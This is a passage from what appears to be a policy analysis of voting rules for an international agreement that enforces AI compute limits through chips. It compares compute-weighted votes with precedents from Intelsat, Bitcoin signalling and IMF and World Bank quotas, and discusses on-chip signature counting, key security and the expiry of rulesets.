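A two-thirds rule would not protect the minority here. China's 10 per cent of the votes would never change the result under either of the first two thresholds. Cases like this are why voting theorists measure voting power separately from vote weight.

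Errors in the count matter most near a threshold. If the true American share were 66 per cent instead of 72, the United States would need at least one ally under the two-thirds rule. A 75 per cent threshold is almost equal to the estimate of the American share from GPU clusters, so a dispute about a few data centres could decide whether the United States needed another member's consent. The members might do better with a threshold well away from every plausible estimate.

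### How governments could gain votes

An attraction of this rule is that it rewards governments for declaring their chips, since hidden chips earn no votes.

But the reward for declaring chips is weakest where hiding them would be most dangerous. Suppose the United States concealed chips worth 5 of its 72 points. It would lose no power, because it would still have 67 of the remaining 95 points, or about 71 per cent, and could pass anything that needed two-thirds. By contrast, a member with 14 per cent of the votes under an 85 per cent threshold is just short of a veto and has a strong reason to declare everything it has.

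A government also has a reason to declare more compute than it has. It could keep obsolete chips plugged in, or count equipment that had never worked. Requiring chips to send a signed reply and pass a performance test would catch most of this, but not a warehouse of working chips that did nothing except answer the test. Counting compute used instead of compute held would exclude those chips, but governments could then gain votes by running pointless calculations.

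A member could also gain votes by adding compute. In the example, one percentage point of the vote corresponds to 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $6 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, so votes would rarely be the main reason for a new data centre. But a government within a point of a veto might still consider $6 billion worth spending. An agreement meant to slow dangerous AI development would then reward a member for buying more AI chips.

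Limits on the number of chips create the opposite problem by freezing vote shares. If three members with 70, 20 and 10 units of compute agree that nobody may add any, their shares stay at 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the two smaller members can never repeal the limit without the largest. Letting each member grow by 10 per cent a year would not change this, because holdings of 77, 22 and 11 units give the same shares. A limit on the size of a single training run does not have this effect, since members could still add chips.

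States have frozen their relative strength before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States were each allowed. It came to resent the ratio and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave. A state whose chips enforced the cap could not leave so easily, so it would be wise to ask for an expiry date or a renewal vote not weighted by compute.

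### Intelsat: votes that followed use

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, tied each member's votes to its use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which had a large technical lead, negotiated the first agreement in 1964 with a small group of allies. The United States kept the negotiations away from the UN and developing countries partly because it expected them to want one vote for each state.

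The negotiators estimated each member's use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the American member, a private company called COMSAT, 61 per cent and Britain, the next largest, 8.4 per cent. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but the shares in the agreement add up to 100 only if it is 61.

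COMSAT, which represented the United States, could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets and the choice of satellite, a decision needed COMSAT's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could block a decision if they voted together. But for some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes after sixty days without agreement. The Europeans could then only delay a decision if the other three supported the United States. Forethought notes that the members decided most things unanimously.

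The agreement also limited all later members to a combined 17 per cent of the votes. The founders would give up votes in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6 per cent. Newcomers could not outvote the country that had started the system, however much they used the satellites. A compute-weighted agreement could protect its founders in the same way, so latecomers from the Global South would have good reason to check for such a clause.

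The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. When the members met in 1969 to negotiate permanent ones, Kuwait's delegates agreed that countries with a larger financial stake should have more say. But they objected to making investment proportional to use, arguing that fewer than ten countries would then control more than two-thirds of the shares (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969).

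The permanent agreement still tied votes to use, but less closely. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), which members signed from 1971, no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which helped small members most. If the same cap were applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the United States would lose 32 percentage points. With twenty other governors, each would gain 1.6 points, which would more than double the vote of a governor that started with 1.5 per cent.

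On Intelsat's board, important decisions needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could alone block a decision under this rule, but a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, however many votes they held. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision. Intelsat also had an assembly in which each state had one vote, though on general policy it could only make recommendations to the board.

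Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from the previous six months' charges. By July 1996 the American share had fallen to 19 per cent, still the largest among 139 members, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). One recalculation raised the American share by about two points, according to Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*.

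A country that starts with a large share of the votes may not keep it if other countries catch up and the rules adjust votes to match. So far compute shows little sign of spreading among countries as satellite use did, since the share owned by the five big American companies has been rising. Intelsat also discouraged members from exaggerating their use, because a larger share required a larger capital contribution. A chip agreement could similarly charge dues on each declared chip, which would discourage governments from declaring chips they don't have but would also give them a reason to hide some of their real ones.

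### Forethought's 52 per cent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes that several governments build highly capable AI together, in a project modelled on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Votes would follow equity, meaning each country's stake in the project, rather than compute, though people sometimes mention the 52 per cent figure alongside compute shares. The treaty would fix the founders' stakes, so allocating their votes would not require counting chips.

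Eight other founders, mostly close American allies and countries that supply the chip industry, would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that obey the project's rules, half of it divided equally among them and half by population, and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

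Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining equity, the American share of the votes would rise from 52 per cent to 52/77, or about 67.5 per cent. The United States could then reach two-thirds of the votes alone, although it would still need five other founders to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty would have to specify whether vote shares are calculated from all equity or only from equity that companies do not hold.

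The plan's process for changing its limit on training runs closely resembles a vote on a ruleset. Members would need the project's approval for runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the project could change that number later. The draft does not list such a change among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it alone. The other founders would have a cruder protection, because the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

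### Bitcoin: signalling with computing power

Bitcoin has used computing power to decide when some changes to its rules take effect. Its *miners* run specialised machines that compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record by making enormous numbers of guesses. A miner with 10 per cent of the computing power therefore adds about 10 per cent of the blocks. Each block has a version field in which the miner can signal support for a change, so counting the signals over a few weeks gives a fair estimate of the computing power behind the change. This requires no inspection of data centres, and machines that are idle or don't exist add nothing to the count.

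Bitcoin's thresholds for changing its rules are very high. Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 34, which Gavin Andresen wrote in 2012, completed a change once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks supported it. Proposal 9, which Pieter Wuille and three other developers wrote in 2015, required support from 1,916 blocks in a period of 2,016, or 95 per cent. Miners could stop a change during that period by withholding support in 101 blocks. In 2021, developers lowered the requirement to 1,815 blocks, or 90 per cent, for a change called Taproot, so blocking it took 202 blocks. Taproot reached the required level within a few weeks.

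An earlier change, Segregated Witness, caused much more trouble. Proposal 141 described how it would rearrange transaction data to make more room in each block. Miners began signalling support in November 2016, but for months well under half of blocks carried the signal, partly because some miners wanted larger blocks instead. Some users then adopted Proposal 148, which made their software reject any block that did not signal support from 1 August 2017. Miners who ignored it risked earning coins that those users would not recognise.

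Proposal 91 in effect lowered the threshold for adopting Segregated Witness from 95 per cent of blocks to 80. If 269 of 336 blocks signalled for the proposal, miners running the new software would start rejecting blocks that did not support Segregated Witness. The proposal passed in July, and Segregated Witness then easily reached 95 per cent because the majority was refusing to build on its opponents' blocks. Some opponents left and started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

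Miners with most of the computing power could not always change Bitcoin's rules. In May 2017 a group of companies, including miners with more than 80 per cent of the computing power, agreed to double the block size later that year. Many users and developers refused to accept the change, and the organisers called it off in November.

The developers who designed signalling mostly saw it as a way to coordinate an upgrade. Proposal 8, a later alternative to Proposal 9, points out that the users' own software ultimately enforces the rules, and it criticises the 95 per cent threshold for giving a small minority of miners a veto. Miners can also signal falsely. In July 2015, just after a change had passed with 95 per cent support, roughly half of the computing power belonged to miners who were not fully checking new blocks, and some of them built on an invalid one.

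Even in Bitcoin mining, somebody has to decide whose compute counts. Most miners combine their machines in pools, and the pool's operator usually sets the signal, so the person voting often does not own the machines. AI compute would be harder to measure, because mining repeats one standard calculation while AI chips do many kinds of work. Those bound by the result would also have fewer choices than Bitcoin users, who could refuse the miners' preferred software or split off into their own currency, because flexHEGs are meant to prevent a chip's owner from choosing a different ruleset.

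## Votes by economic weight, as in the IMF and the World Bank

A chip agreement could give powerful states more votes based on the size of their economies, rather than their compute. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency and advises its members on economic policy, has weighted votes largely this way since the 1940s. The World Bank, which lends mainly for development, uses a similar system. If a chip agreement copied either system, the United States would still have the largest share of votes, but far less than the 72 per cent it would have if votes were weighted by compute.

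### Quotas and basic votes

Each IMF member has a *quota*, which is the amount of money it subscribes to the Fund. The quota sets the most a member must provide, determines its voting power and affects how much it can borrow (Beijing Review, 2010). The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus *basic votes*, which are the same for every member.

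Ethiopia has an IMF quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. Because of the basic votes, Ethiopia has 0.09 per cent of votes with 0.06 per cent of quotas. Tuvalu, which has one of the smallest quotas, gets only 25 votes from its quota and the same 1,452 basic votes.

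A member's share of the votes is *b*/*n* + (1 − *b*)*q*, where *b* is the share of all votes that are basic votes, *n* is the number of members, and *q* is the member's share of total quotas. At the IMF *b* is about 5.5 per cent and *n* is 191, so every member starts with about 0.03 per cent of the votes.

Each member originally had 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 per cent of the total. That number stayed the same while quotas grew, so by 2008 basic votes made up only about 2 per cent. Members then agreed to increase them and, as an IMF paper on the reform describes, to keep them at a constant ratio to total votes. A chip agreement meant to protect small members would also do better to fix basic votes as a share of the total than as a number per member.

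### The American veto

The IMF decides most matters by a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as the interest rate on its loans, need 70 per cent of all votes, and the most important ones, including changes to quotas, need 85 per cent. (Amending the IMF's founding treaty also requires the consent of three-fifths of the members.)

The table below converts quota shares into vote shares. The quota figures for Japan, China and India come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the total for sub-Saharan Africa is approximate.

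| Member or group | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (about 48 countries) | 3.7% | 4.9% |

All the other members together have about 83.5 per cent of the votes, so they cannot reach 85 per cent without the United States. No other member has a veto of its own. (The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts American voting power at 17.43 per cent, but that appears to be the American share of quotas.)

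Other members can block such a decision only if several large ones combine. Japan, China and India together have about 14.9 per cent of the votes, which is just too little. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14.2 per cent and would need another sizeable member, such as Saudi Arabia.

The American veto depends on basic votes being a small share of the total. If they rose from 5.5 per cent to just over 14 per cent, with quotas unchanged, the American share would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points, but that would take it below 15 per cent, and the United States could no longer block the most important decisions alone. Sub-Saharan Africa's share would rise to nearly 7 per cent.

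### How the quota formula works

The IMF has a formula for estimating what a member's quota ought to be. It uses four measures, each expressed as the member's share of the total for all members:

*S* = (0.50 *Y* + 0.30 *O* + 0.15 *V* + 0.05 *R*)⁰·⁹⁵

*Y* is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. It is a weighted average of GDP at market exchange rates (60 per cent) and GDP at purchasing power parity (40 per cent), which adjusts for price differences and so makes poorer economies look larger. Developing countries had long wanted that adjustment, according to an IMF article on the 2008 reform.

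*O* is openness, the sum of a country's current payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers. *V* is variability, which measures how much its current receipts and net capital flows fluctuate. *R* is its average holdings of foreign currency, gold and other official reserves. The power of 0.95 slightly reduces large members' shares and increases those of small members. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

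Suppose a fund has only two members, a rich country called Northland and a poorer one called Southland.

| | Weight | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | | 80% | 20% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | | 70% | 30% |
| Blended GDP | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| Openness | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Variability | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| Reserves | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 70.5% | 29.5% |
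| After compression and rescaling | | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Votes, if 5.5% are basic votes | | 68.5% | 31.5% |

Northland's weighted average is 38 + 21 + 9 + 2.5, or 70.5 per cent. Raising 0.705 to the power of 0.95 gives 0.717, and doing the same to Southland's 0.295 gives 0.314. These add up to 1.031, so dividing each by 1.031 gives the rescaled shares. Southland has a fifth of the combined economy at market rates but gets nearly a third of the votes, mostly because of the other measures in the formula. Compression has little effect here but matters more when members differ greatly in size. For example, it raises the share of a member with 0.1 per cent by about 28 per cent relative to that of a member with 15 per cent.

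### Why actual quotas differ from the formula

The quota formula only guides negotiations. The IMF updates the formula's data every year, including in September 2025, but quotas change only when members agree to change them. China's actual quota share is roughly half of what the formula would give it with recent data.

Correcting this is difficult because one member's share can rise only if another's falls, and the IMF cannot cut a member's quota without its consent. Members usually raise total quotas instead and divide the increase, often mainly in proportion to existing quotas. An IMF staff paper reviews how earlier adjustments were designed to achieve the broad consensus that a change requires. The need for consensus helps explain why so much of the old distribution survives.

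There are also political reasons. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, point to American and Japanese reluctance to give China a substantially larger role. The Brazilian article *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) gives the example of Japan, which still has a slightly larger share than China although Japan's economy is now much smaller.

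### Three attempts at reform

In December 2010 the IMF's members approved a package that doubled quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies and other under-represented countries. The Obama administration supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the package took effect in January 2016. That year the IMF (2016) again extended the deadline for members to consent to their new quotas, and two members had still not consented by October 2025.

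The next increase has also been waiting for Congress. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent rise in all quotas, according to the IMF (2023). The American governor must have voted for it, because the other members together don't have that many votes. But no quota can rise until members with 85 per cent of total quotas have each consented in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so. The United States had not, and without it the total could reach only about 82.6 per cent.

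A US spending bill that passed in March 2026 left out the increase, Lawder reported for Reuters. In May the IMF's Board moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the administration was still seeking congressional approval, IANS reported in *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

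This process resembles collecting signatures for a chip update, and it shows that a government's representative may support a change for years without being able to give that government's consent. If a national legislature had to approve each signature on a rule change, a few legislators could delay a new limit for everyone.

The 2023 increase is proportional to existing quotas, so it would not redistribute votes. Context.ph reported that members left redistribution and a possible new formula to the following review, the seventeenth. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) reports that in April 2026 members adopted principles for the reform by consensus, the Diriyah Guiding Principles. They have not agreed on a formula or on new shares. Bessent said in October that any realignment should reflect members' positions in the world economy and use a new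 formula. Nordquist and Christoph expect the review to conclude in 2028 and think that many members will regard it as illegitimate if China's and India's shares don't rise.

A chip agreement should specify in advance how its voting weights will change. If changing them takes 85 per cent of the votes, a member with 16 per cent can preserve its advantage indefinitely. Recalculating the weights automatically, as Intelsat did each year, would avoid that, but members would have to accept whatever the formula produced.

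### Shares in the World Bank

The World Bank is a group of organisations with separate voting rules. In its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), about 5 per cent of votes are set aside as basic votes, and the rest are allocated in proportion to the shares each member owns. Members pay only a small part of the price of their shares in cash and promise to pay the rest if the bank cannot meet its debts. This promise lets the bank borrow cheaply from investors.

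Economic size influences how many shares a member may buy, but so do past contributions and bargaining. Of the World Bank Group's two other main lending arms, the one for private companies ties votes to capital, and the one for the poorest countries ties them to donors' contributions. The group's investment insurer, however, adds *parity votes* so that developed and developing countries have equal voting power overall, as Forethought describes. Economic weighting can therefore coexist with a fixed balance between rich and poor members, if the rich members are willing to give up their majority.

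The United States has just under 16 per cent of the IBRD's votes. This lets it block changes to the founding treaty, which need 85 per cent, but not capital increases, which need only 75 per cent. In practice its support matters for capital increases too. Members approved a $13 billion capital increase for the World Bank in 2018 after the United States backed a package under which the bank would lend less to countries like China and charge them more. The package also gave large emerging economies more votes, according to an AFP report carried by Space War, *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018). The IBRD was due to review its shareholding again in 2025, but no new distribution of votes appears to have resulted by late 2026.

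### What the weights do when nobody votes

Both institutions make most decisions without a formal vote. The IMF's Board has 25 directors. The largest members each choose their own director, while smaller members form groups that each elect one to cast all their votes together. The directors usually talk until none of them objects strongly enough to demand a vote.

Directors may not even meet for routine business. In 2025, IMF staff asked the Board to approve extending a quota deadline on a *lapse-of-time* basis, meaning that a decision passes on a set date unless a director asks to discuss it. Silence therefore helps a decision pass, whereas on a chip it would count against an update.

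Votes still affect these discussions because every director can work out who would win a vote. A group with enough votes to block a proposal can ask for changes before anyone circulates a final text. The IMF has also used vote weights to add up decisions that governments made separately. In remarks carried by The NewsMarket, an IMF official explained that the Fund could resume dealings with Venezuela because members with a majority of the voting power had established relations with it.

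The influence of votes is hard to separate from that of money and diplomatic pressure. In October 2025, France and 18 other shareholding countries signed a letter supporting the World Bank's climate work. The United States refused to sign and pressed the bank to abandon its target of devoting 45 per cent of lending to projects with climate benefits. The bank dropped the target in June 2026, as The Straits Times' *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45 pct of lending resources* reported. But it extended its broader climate plan, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted to expire. The United States got much of what it asked for without winning a vote, though its share of the votes was probably only one reason.

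An update to the chips would need signatures, so members who had stayed silent during this informal process to avoid an argument would have to decide whether to support it.

### What economic weight would mean for chips

Three measures in the IMF formula have little to do with AI. Openness and variability are partly meant to show which countries might need a loan, and the IMF's *Quota Formula Review* examined how closely they track members' need for IMF loans. Reserves help show which countries can afford to lend. A chip agreement could reasonably drop all three and use GDP alone.

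That choice would matter a great deal. The table below compares the IMF's current votes with blended GDP and with Epoch AI's estimate of where AI compute is located. Blended GDP uses the formula's 60/40 mix and approximate IMF estimates for 2025.

| | IMF votes | Blended GDP | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | about 21.5% | 72% |
| China | 6.1% | about 18% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 77.4% | about 60.5% | 18% |

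If a change needed 85 per cent of the votes, only the United States could veto it alone under the IMF's current weights. If votes followed blended GDP, China could too. The United States would therefore have a reason to propose the IMF's current weights, which many states already use, while China would have a reason to ask for a new calculation.

If either version replaced votes by compute, the United States would lose most of its votes and could no longer pass anything alone, even by simple majority. European countries would probably gain the most. The 27 members of the European Union have about a quarter of the IMF's votes, which is more than the combined share of compute that Epoch AI estimates for all countries outside the United States and China. The EU's share is this large partly because quotas change slowly and partly because the openness measure counts trade between European countries.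 India, Brazil and most of Africa would also gain votes, while some small states with large data centres would lose them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has about 0.5 per cent of the IMF's votes but probably a larger share of AI compute.

Developing countries would have more influence than under compute weighting but would still find it hard to pass a change on their own. Under the IMF's weights, the G7 and the rest of the European Union, 31 countries in all, have about 54 per cent of the votes, enough to pass any change that needed a simple majority. The remaining members have about 46 per cent. If most of them voted together, they could block a change that needed 70 per cent.

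A GDP count would be easier to maintain than a chip count, because countries already publish GDP figures and a government could not gain votes by stockpiling chips. It is less clear what GDP would represent in a chip agreement.

Economic weight could stand for a country's ability to pay for the engineers and inspectors the body would need. That is a reason to charge rich countries more, but they need not get more votes in return. The United Nations charges richer members more and still gives all members equal votes in the General Assembly.

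GDP could also serve as a measure of economic exposure to AI, because a larger economy has more businesses that might profit from a new model or lose money because of a limit. But GDP is a poor measure of exposure to a catastrophe, because it measures income rather than the number of people at risk. Luxembourg has more than four times Ethiopia's IMF quota, although Ethiopia has roughly 200 times as many people.

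A third possibility is that GDP reflects a state's general influence. An agreement is unlikely to work if the largest economies oppose it, so giving them more votes might keep them involved. This seems the most straightforward argument for economic weighting, but GDP can be a misleading guide to influence over AI. Japan has nearly twice the IMF votes that the size of its economy would now give it, but a similar share of votes on AI rules would not help it stop a training run in the United States.

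### A rule made for lenders

Developing countries have long complained that they have too little say at the IMF and the World Bank. Forethought summarises their view that loans come with counterproductive conditions, and that World Bank lending favours countries on good terms with the creditors. The governments with the most votes rarely borrow from either institution, so the conditions mostly apply to countries with fewer votes.

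The creditors can reply that their money is at stake. If borrowers controlled a fund, they could vote themselves easier terms, and the countries supplying the money might stop, leaving poor countries with more votes in a fund that has less to lend. Bessent's repeated support for a "quota-based" IMF fits this view, since quotas tie a country's votes to its contribution.

The connection between contributions and votes is looser than the creditors' argument implies. The IMF also has standing credit lines from 40 participants in case its quota money runs short. Japan provides about 18 per cent of the total, but this gives it no extra votes. Forethought cites the criticism that ownership of the World Bank once closely matched financial contributions, but that some major shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to what membership costs them.

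Even if the creditors are right about lending, their argument probably does not apply to chips, because compute holders would not be paying into a common fund, though they would be accepting limits on their own chips. A country with a large economy but few chips would receive votes while paying nothing and giving up very little.

AI rules enforced by chips would also bind countries that don't need IMF loans, because the limits would already be in their chips. The IMF has rules for all its members, but it has the most power over those that need its money. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in April 2026 that Brazil and India don't need loans but still need the IMF to monitor their economies. They can usually ignore its advice if they dislike it.

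Forethought's informal review raises a similar doubt, noting that states may accept weighted voting specifically in lending institutions, or where members contribute substantial sums. It adds that most of the opposition seems to come from developing countries. China's position suggests that interests matter at least as much as principle. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China led other countries in founding, also weights votes by contributions and gives China about 26 per cent. Its most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China can block them, much as the United States can at the IMF.

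The argument for giving contributors more votes would be stronger if a chip agreement included a fund, perhaps to buy computing for poorer members or compensate companies harmed by a limit. Contributors could then reasonably expect more say over how the fund spent its money, but not necessarily over the limits themselves. Members could use separate voting rules for the two kinds of decision.

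## Counting votes on the chip, and what follows a failed vote

Whatever the vote weights, votes must be counted before a chip accepts an update. The chip could count them itself by checking each member's signature against a stored list. Or members could vote in a meeting, as they do at the UN, and one international body could sign the result. Members would also have to decide what the chips do if a ruleset expires before its replacement passes. That decision can matter as much as the vote weights, because it determines what happens to everyone else when a state withholds its votes.

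### One signature or many

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which a single authority, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body, would issue licences for a certain amount of computation. A chip that had used up its licence would shut down or slow severely. The authority could adopt any voting rule, because the chips would check only its signature. It could ignore abstentions, hold a secret ballot or change the vote weights without updating any chips.

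Members would have to trust the officials holding the signing key to sign every update that passed and nothing else. The host government might pressure those officials, and a thief with the key could send any ruleset to every chip. Members would probably notice a false update, since they know how they voted, but some chips might already have installed it. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that concentrates the power to disable chips remotely.

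If the chips count the votes, members don't need to trust a secretariat to report the result, but they do need to trust the counting code, the list of keys and votes inside each chip, and each other's ability to keep keys safe. The manufacturer would load the first list during assembly, so inspectors would have to check it there. Ansari rates sharing control of training runs by requiring several parties' signatures as speculative, the lowest of his four grades. It has no prototype, and it is unclear how members would manage the keys or what would happen if a member didn't respond.

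The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, could serve as a model for a compromise. Its *root keys*, which their holders should keep offline, sign a root file that lists which other keys a device trusts and for what purpose. The file also sets the minimum number of signatures for each purpose, according to the framework's *Roles and metadata*. In a chip agreement, the members could hold the root keys and give an international body a separate key for routine updates. If the body misused its key, the members could revoke it once enough of them signed a new root file without it.

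### Adding up signatures

Petrie and Aarne describe the on-chip vote count as a short program. It takes the update, its signatures, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required, *k*.

The guarantee processor calculates a *hash* of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, ignoring any from a signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key. It accepts the update once it finds *k* valid signatures, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

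This gives every signer one vote. For weighted voting, the list must also contain each state's number of votes:

```
function accept(update, signatures, table, threshold):
    fingerprint = hash(update)
    counted = empty set
    total = 0
    for each (state, signature) in signatures:
        if state is not in table: skip
        if state is in counted: skip
        if signature matches fingerprint and table[state].key:
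            add state to counted
            total = total + table[state].votes
    return (total >= threshold)
```

In the earlier example of four states, A has 4 votes, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1, and the threshold is 7. If A and B sign an update, their votes total 7 and the chip accepts it. If B, C and D sign, their votes total only 6 and the chip rejects the update, even though three of the four states support it. A chip that counted signers instead, with *k* set at 3, would reject the first update and accept the second. The votes should be whole numbers, because chips that rounded fractions differently might reach different results in a close vote.

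Members could also weight votes using the original program by giving A four keys, B three, and so on. A government could then hand its keys to several officials. Aarne and Petrie note that these officials could vote differently from each other, but expect governments to make them vote as a bloc. With several keys per state, counting each key only once would be important. The flexHEG program checks for duplicate names, so it would count a key twice if someone had listed it under two names. The Update Framework avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from the key itself.

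### Why abstaining means voting no

Abstaining counts as a no vote because both programs count only signatures in favour. The chip can't detect whether a signature is missing because a government opposed the update, abstained, lost its key or was in the middle of a coup.

Letting members sign votes against an update would not help, because whoever delivers the update to the chip could leave those votes out. Petrie and colleagues make a similar point about remote off-switches, which cannot rely on a "stop" message because the chip's owner could block it.

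Signed abstentions could work, however, if they reduced the number of votes an update needed, because the update's supporters would then want the chip to receive them. Suppose a chip requires votes from two-thirds of all members except those that have signed an abstention on that update. In the earlier example of 120 states in favour, 5 against and 68 abstaining, the requirement would fall from 129 votes to 84, and the update would pass. This is closer to the General Assembly's rule, though states that didn't respond at all would still count against the update.

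### What key-keeping asks of small states

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers how to protect the keys in a related design, in which chips stop working without regular authorisation. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would stop the chips permanently, and one who copied the keys could authorise unlimited use. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specialised devices called hardware security modules, controlling access to the rooms that contain them, and storing encrypted backups in several places. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

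A small state could probably manage the equipment, but might struggle to find the staff. Its officials would have to keep the key safe through changes of government, sign at short notice, and check that the file they sign is the one their government approved. Some states might ask an ally or a cloud company to look after their keys, but whoever held the keys could then cast those states' votes.

Lost keys make every later proposal harder to pass. If 10 of 193 states lost theirs, a rule that required 129 signatures would need 70.5 per cent of the remaining 183 states, instead of 66.8 per cent of all 193. The members could replace the lost keys through an update. But if every approver had to sign every update, one lost key would block its own replacement. A lower threshold for replacing keys would solve this, but it would also let the other members take a dissenting state's vote and give it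 to someone else.

The danger from a stolen key depends on how votes are weighted. If every state had one vote, a thief who stole a state's key would gain one vote in 193, but if votes were weighted by compute, a thief who stole a single American key would gain 72 per cent of the votes, enough to pass anything that needed two-thirds. Large members would therefore have a good reason to divide their votes among several keys.

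### When the weights change

Any change in vote weights has to reach every chip, and some chips will get it late. They might be in storage, or their operator might have postponed the update. Suppose that a change needs 51 of 100 votes and the members agree on a new table:

| State | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 |
| B | 25 | 33 |
| C | 15 | 19 |

A's signature alone is enough to change a rule on chips that hold the old table, but not on updated ones. Together, B and C have 52 votes on the updated chips and 40 on the others. A could therefore loosen a limit on the old chips while B and C tightened it on the new ones. A could also sign an update giving itself all 100 votes on the old chips, and those chips would then never accept the new table without A's consent.

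A would also have to agree to the new table, because adopting it takes 51 votes under the old one and B and C don't have them. The original code could require regular recalculation, as Intelsat's agreement did, but a guarantee processor cannot measure a country's GDP or count the world's chips, so someone would have to sign the new figures. Members might still need an international body to supply the weights, even if they wanted their chips to count votes so that they didn't have to trust one.

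One remedy is to give each table a number, a start date and an end date, and to make each chip reject any table with a lower number than its current one. If the old table ended on 31 March, from 1 April a chip in storage would use it only to check the next table. This requires a clock that the owner can't alter, which Petrie and Aarne already want for other rules.

Dates alone would not stop A from signing a rival table for the old chips, since its 60 votes would still be enough to approve a successor. A higher threshold for changing tables, such as 75 votes, would force A to find a partner. Late installation could also make a chip reject a legitimate update. If A passed one alone on 20 March, its signature would be worth only 48 votes on a chip that tried to install it in April. The members could avoid this by collecting extra signatures or holding no votes just before the table changes.

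Another remedy is to stop outdated chips from running. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that specify the oldest software version a chip may use. An outdated chip that received such a licence would have to update before it could continue, and a chip that received no licence would eventually stop.

If each chip needed its own licence, governments couldn't sign them all. Petrie's illustrative figures are a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and two licences a day for each circuit, which comes to two billion licences a day. An automated service would have to issue them. The Update Framework similarly uses an automated key to certify which files are the newest. A thief could do little harm with that key because it can't approve new software. But if chips needed the service's licences to run, whoever controlled the service could stop the chips by switching it off.

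### Expiry and extension

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each rule change. The update sets when the new ruleset expires, perhaps after three months, but a smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, can extend it.

Suppose there are five approvers and the current ruleset expires on 31 March. Four want a tighter limit but the fifth refuses, so the change fails. Any three can then extend the old ruleset until 30 June. Without this option, the fifth could demand major concessions in return for keeping the world's chips running past 31 March. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could even disable everyone else's by refusing to sign, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

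The threshold for extensions also determines how many approvers it takes to block one. Under majority rule, three of five approvers must refuse to stop an extension, but only two of three, and those two could threaten to refuse unless the third made concessions. If a single signature could extend a ruleset, nobody could make such a threat. But after everyone had agreed to stricter rules, one approver might quietly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Requiring more signatures or having chips report which ruleset they were running would reduce this risk but not remove it.

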